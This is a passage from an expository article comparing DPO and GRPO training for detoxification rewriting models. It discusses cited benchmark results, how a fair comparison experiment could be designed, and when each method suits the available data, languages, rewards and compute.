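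In other fields, the ranking changes with the task. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) gave DPO and GRPO the same reward models and the same number of images per prompt. DPO did better on the benchmark used for training, but GRPO did better on another. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fine-tuning a planner with DPO led to a success rate of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for GRPO.

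A fair test on detoxification could follow the image study's design. Researchers could start from one SFT rewriter and train copies with offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO, using the same reward and the same number of generated rewrites. A separate classifier would score toxicity, and people would judge whether each rewrite still made the writer's point. Each method would need several runs, because the differences between methods could easily be as small as the variation between runs.

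### When each method is the better choice

DPO is the natural choice when good preference pairs already exist, especially if some of the rejected texts are harmless but unfaithful. Such pairs can include human judgements of meaning that no available reward captures. But many languages lack even ordinary pairs of toxic sentences and rewrites. In 2025, Kozlovskiy and colleagues found no paired datasets for Italian, Hebrew, Hinglish, Tatar or Japanese. GRPO doesn't need pairs, so it is attractive for these languages if the reward works in them. That requirement is a serious limitation, because even the larger guard models did poorly on Hindi written in Latin letters.

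GRPO makes more sense when the reward measures both toxicity and meaning well, including in outputs the model has not yet learned to write. If the only reward is a small toxicity classifier, offline DPO with checked pairs is probably safer, although it can over-optimise too. Iterative DPO is a reasonable compromise when people can check a few thousand pairs between rounds but cannot supervise training continuously.

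Limited computing power also favours DPO, particularly if the researchers expect to try many settings. GRPO's computing needs are modest for rewriting, though, where most outputs are a single sentence and Yu and colleagues needed only one GPU.

GRPO also depends more on what the model can already do, because GRPO can reinforce only outputs that the model produces. Yu and colleagues' Llama model did much worse without SFT. DPO can learn from human rewrites that the model would rarely produce, but it too tends to work better after SFT on the chosen texts. SFT is therefore a sensible step before either method when a few thousand faithful rewrites are available.
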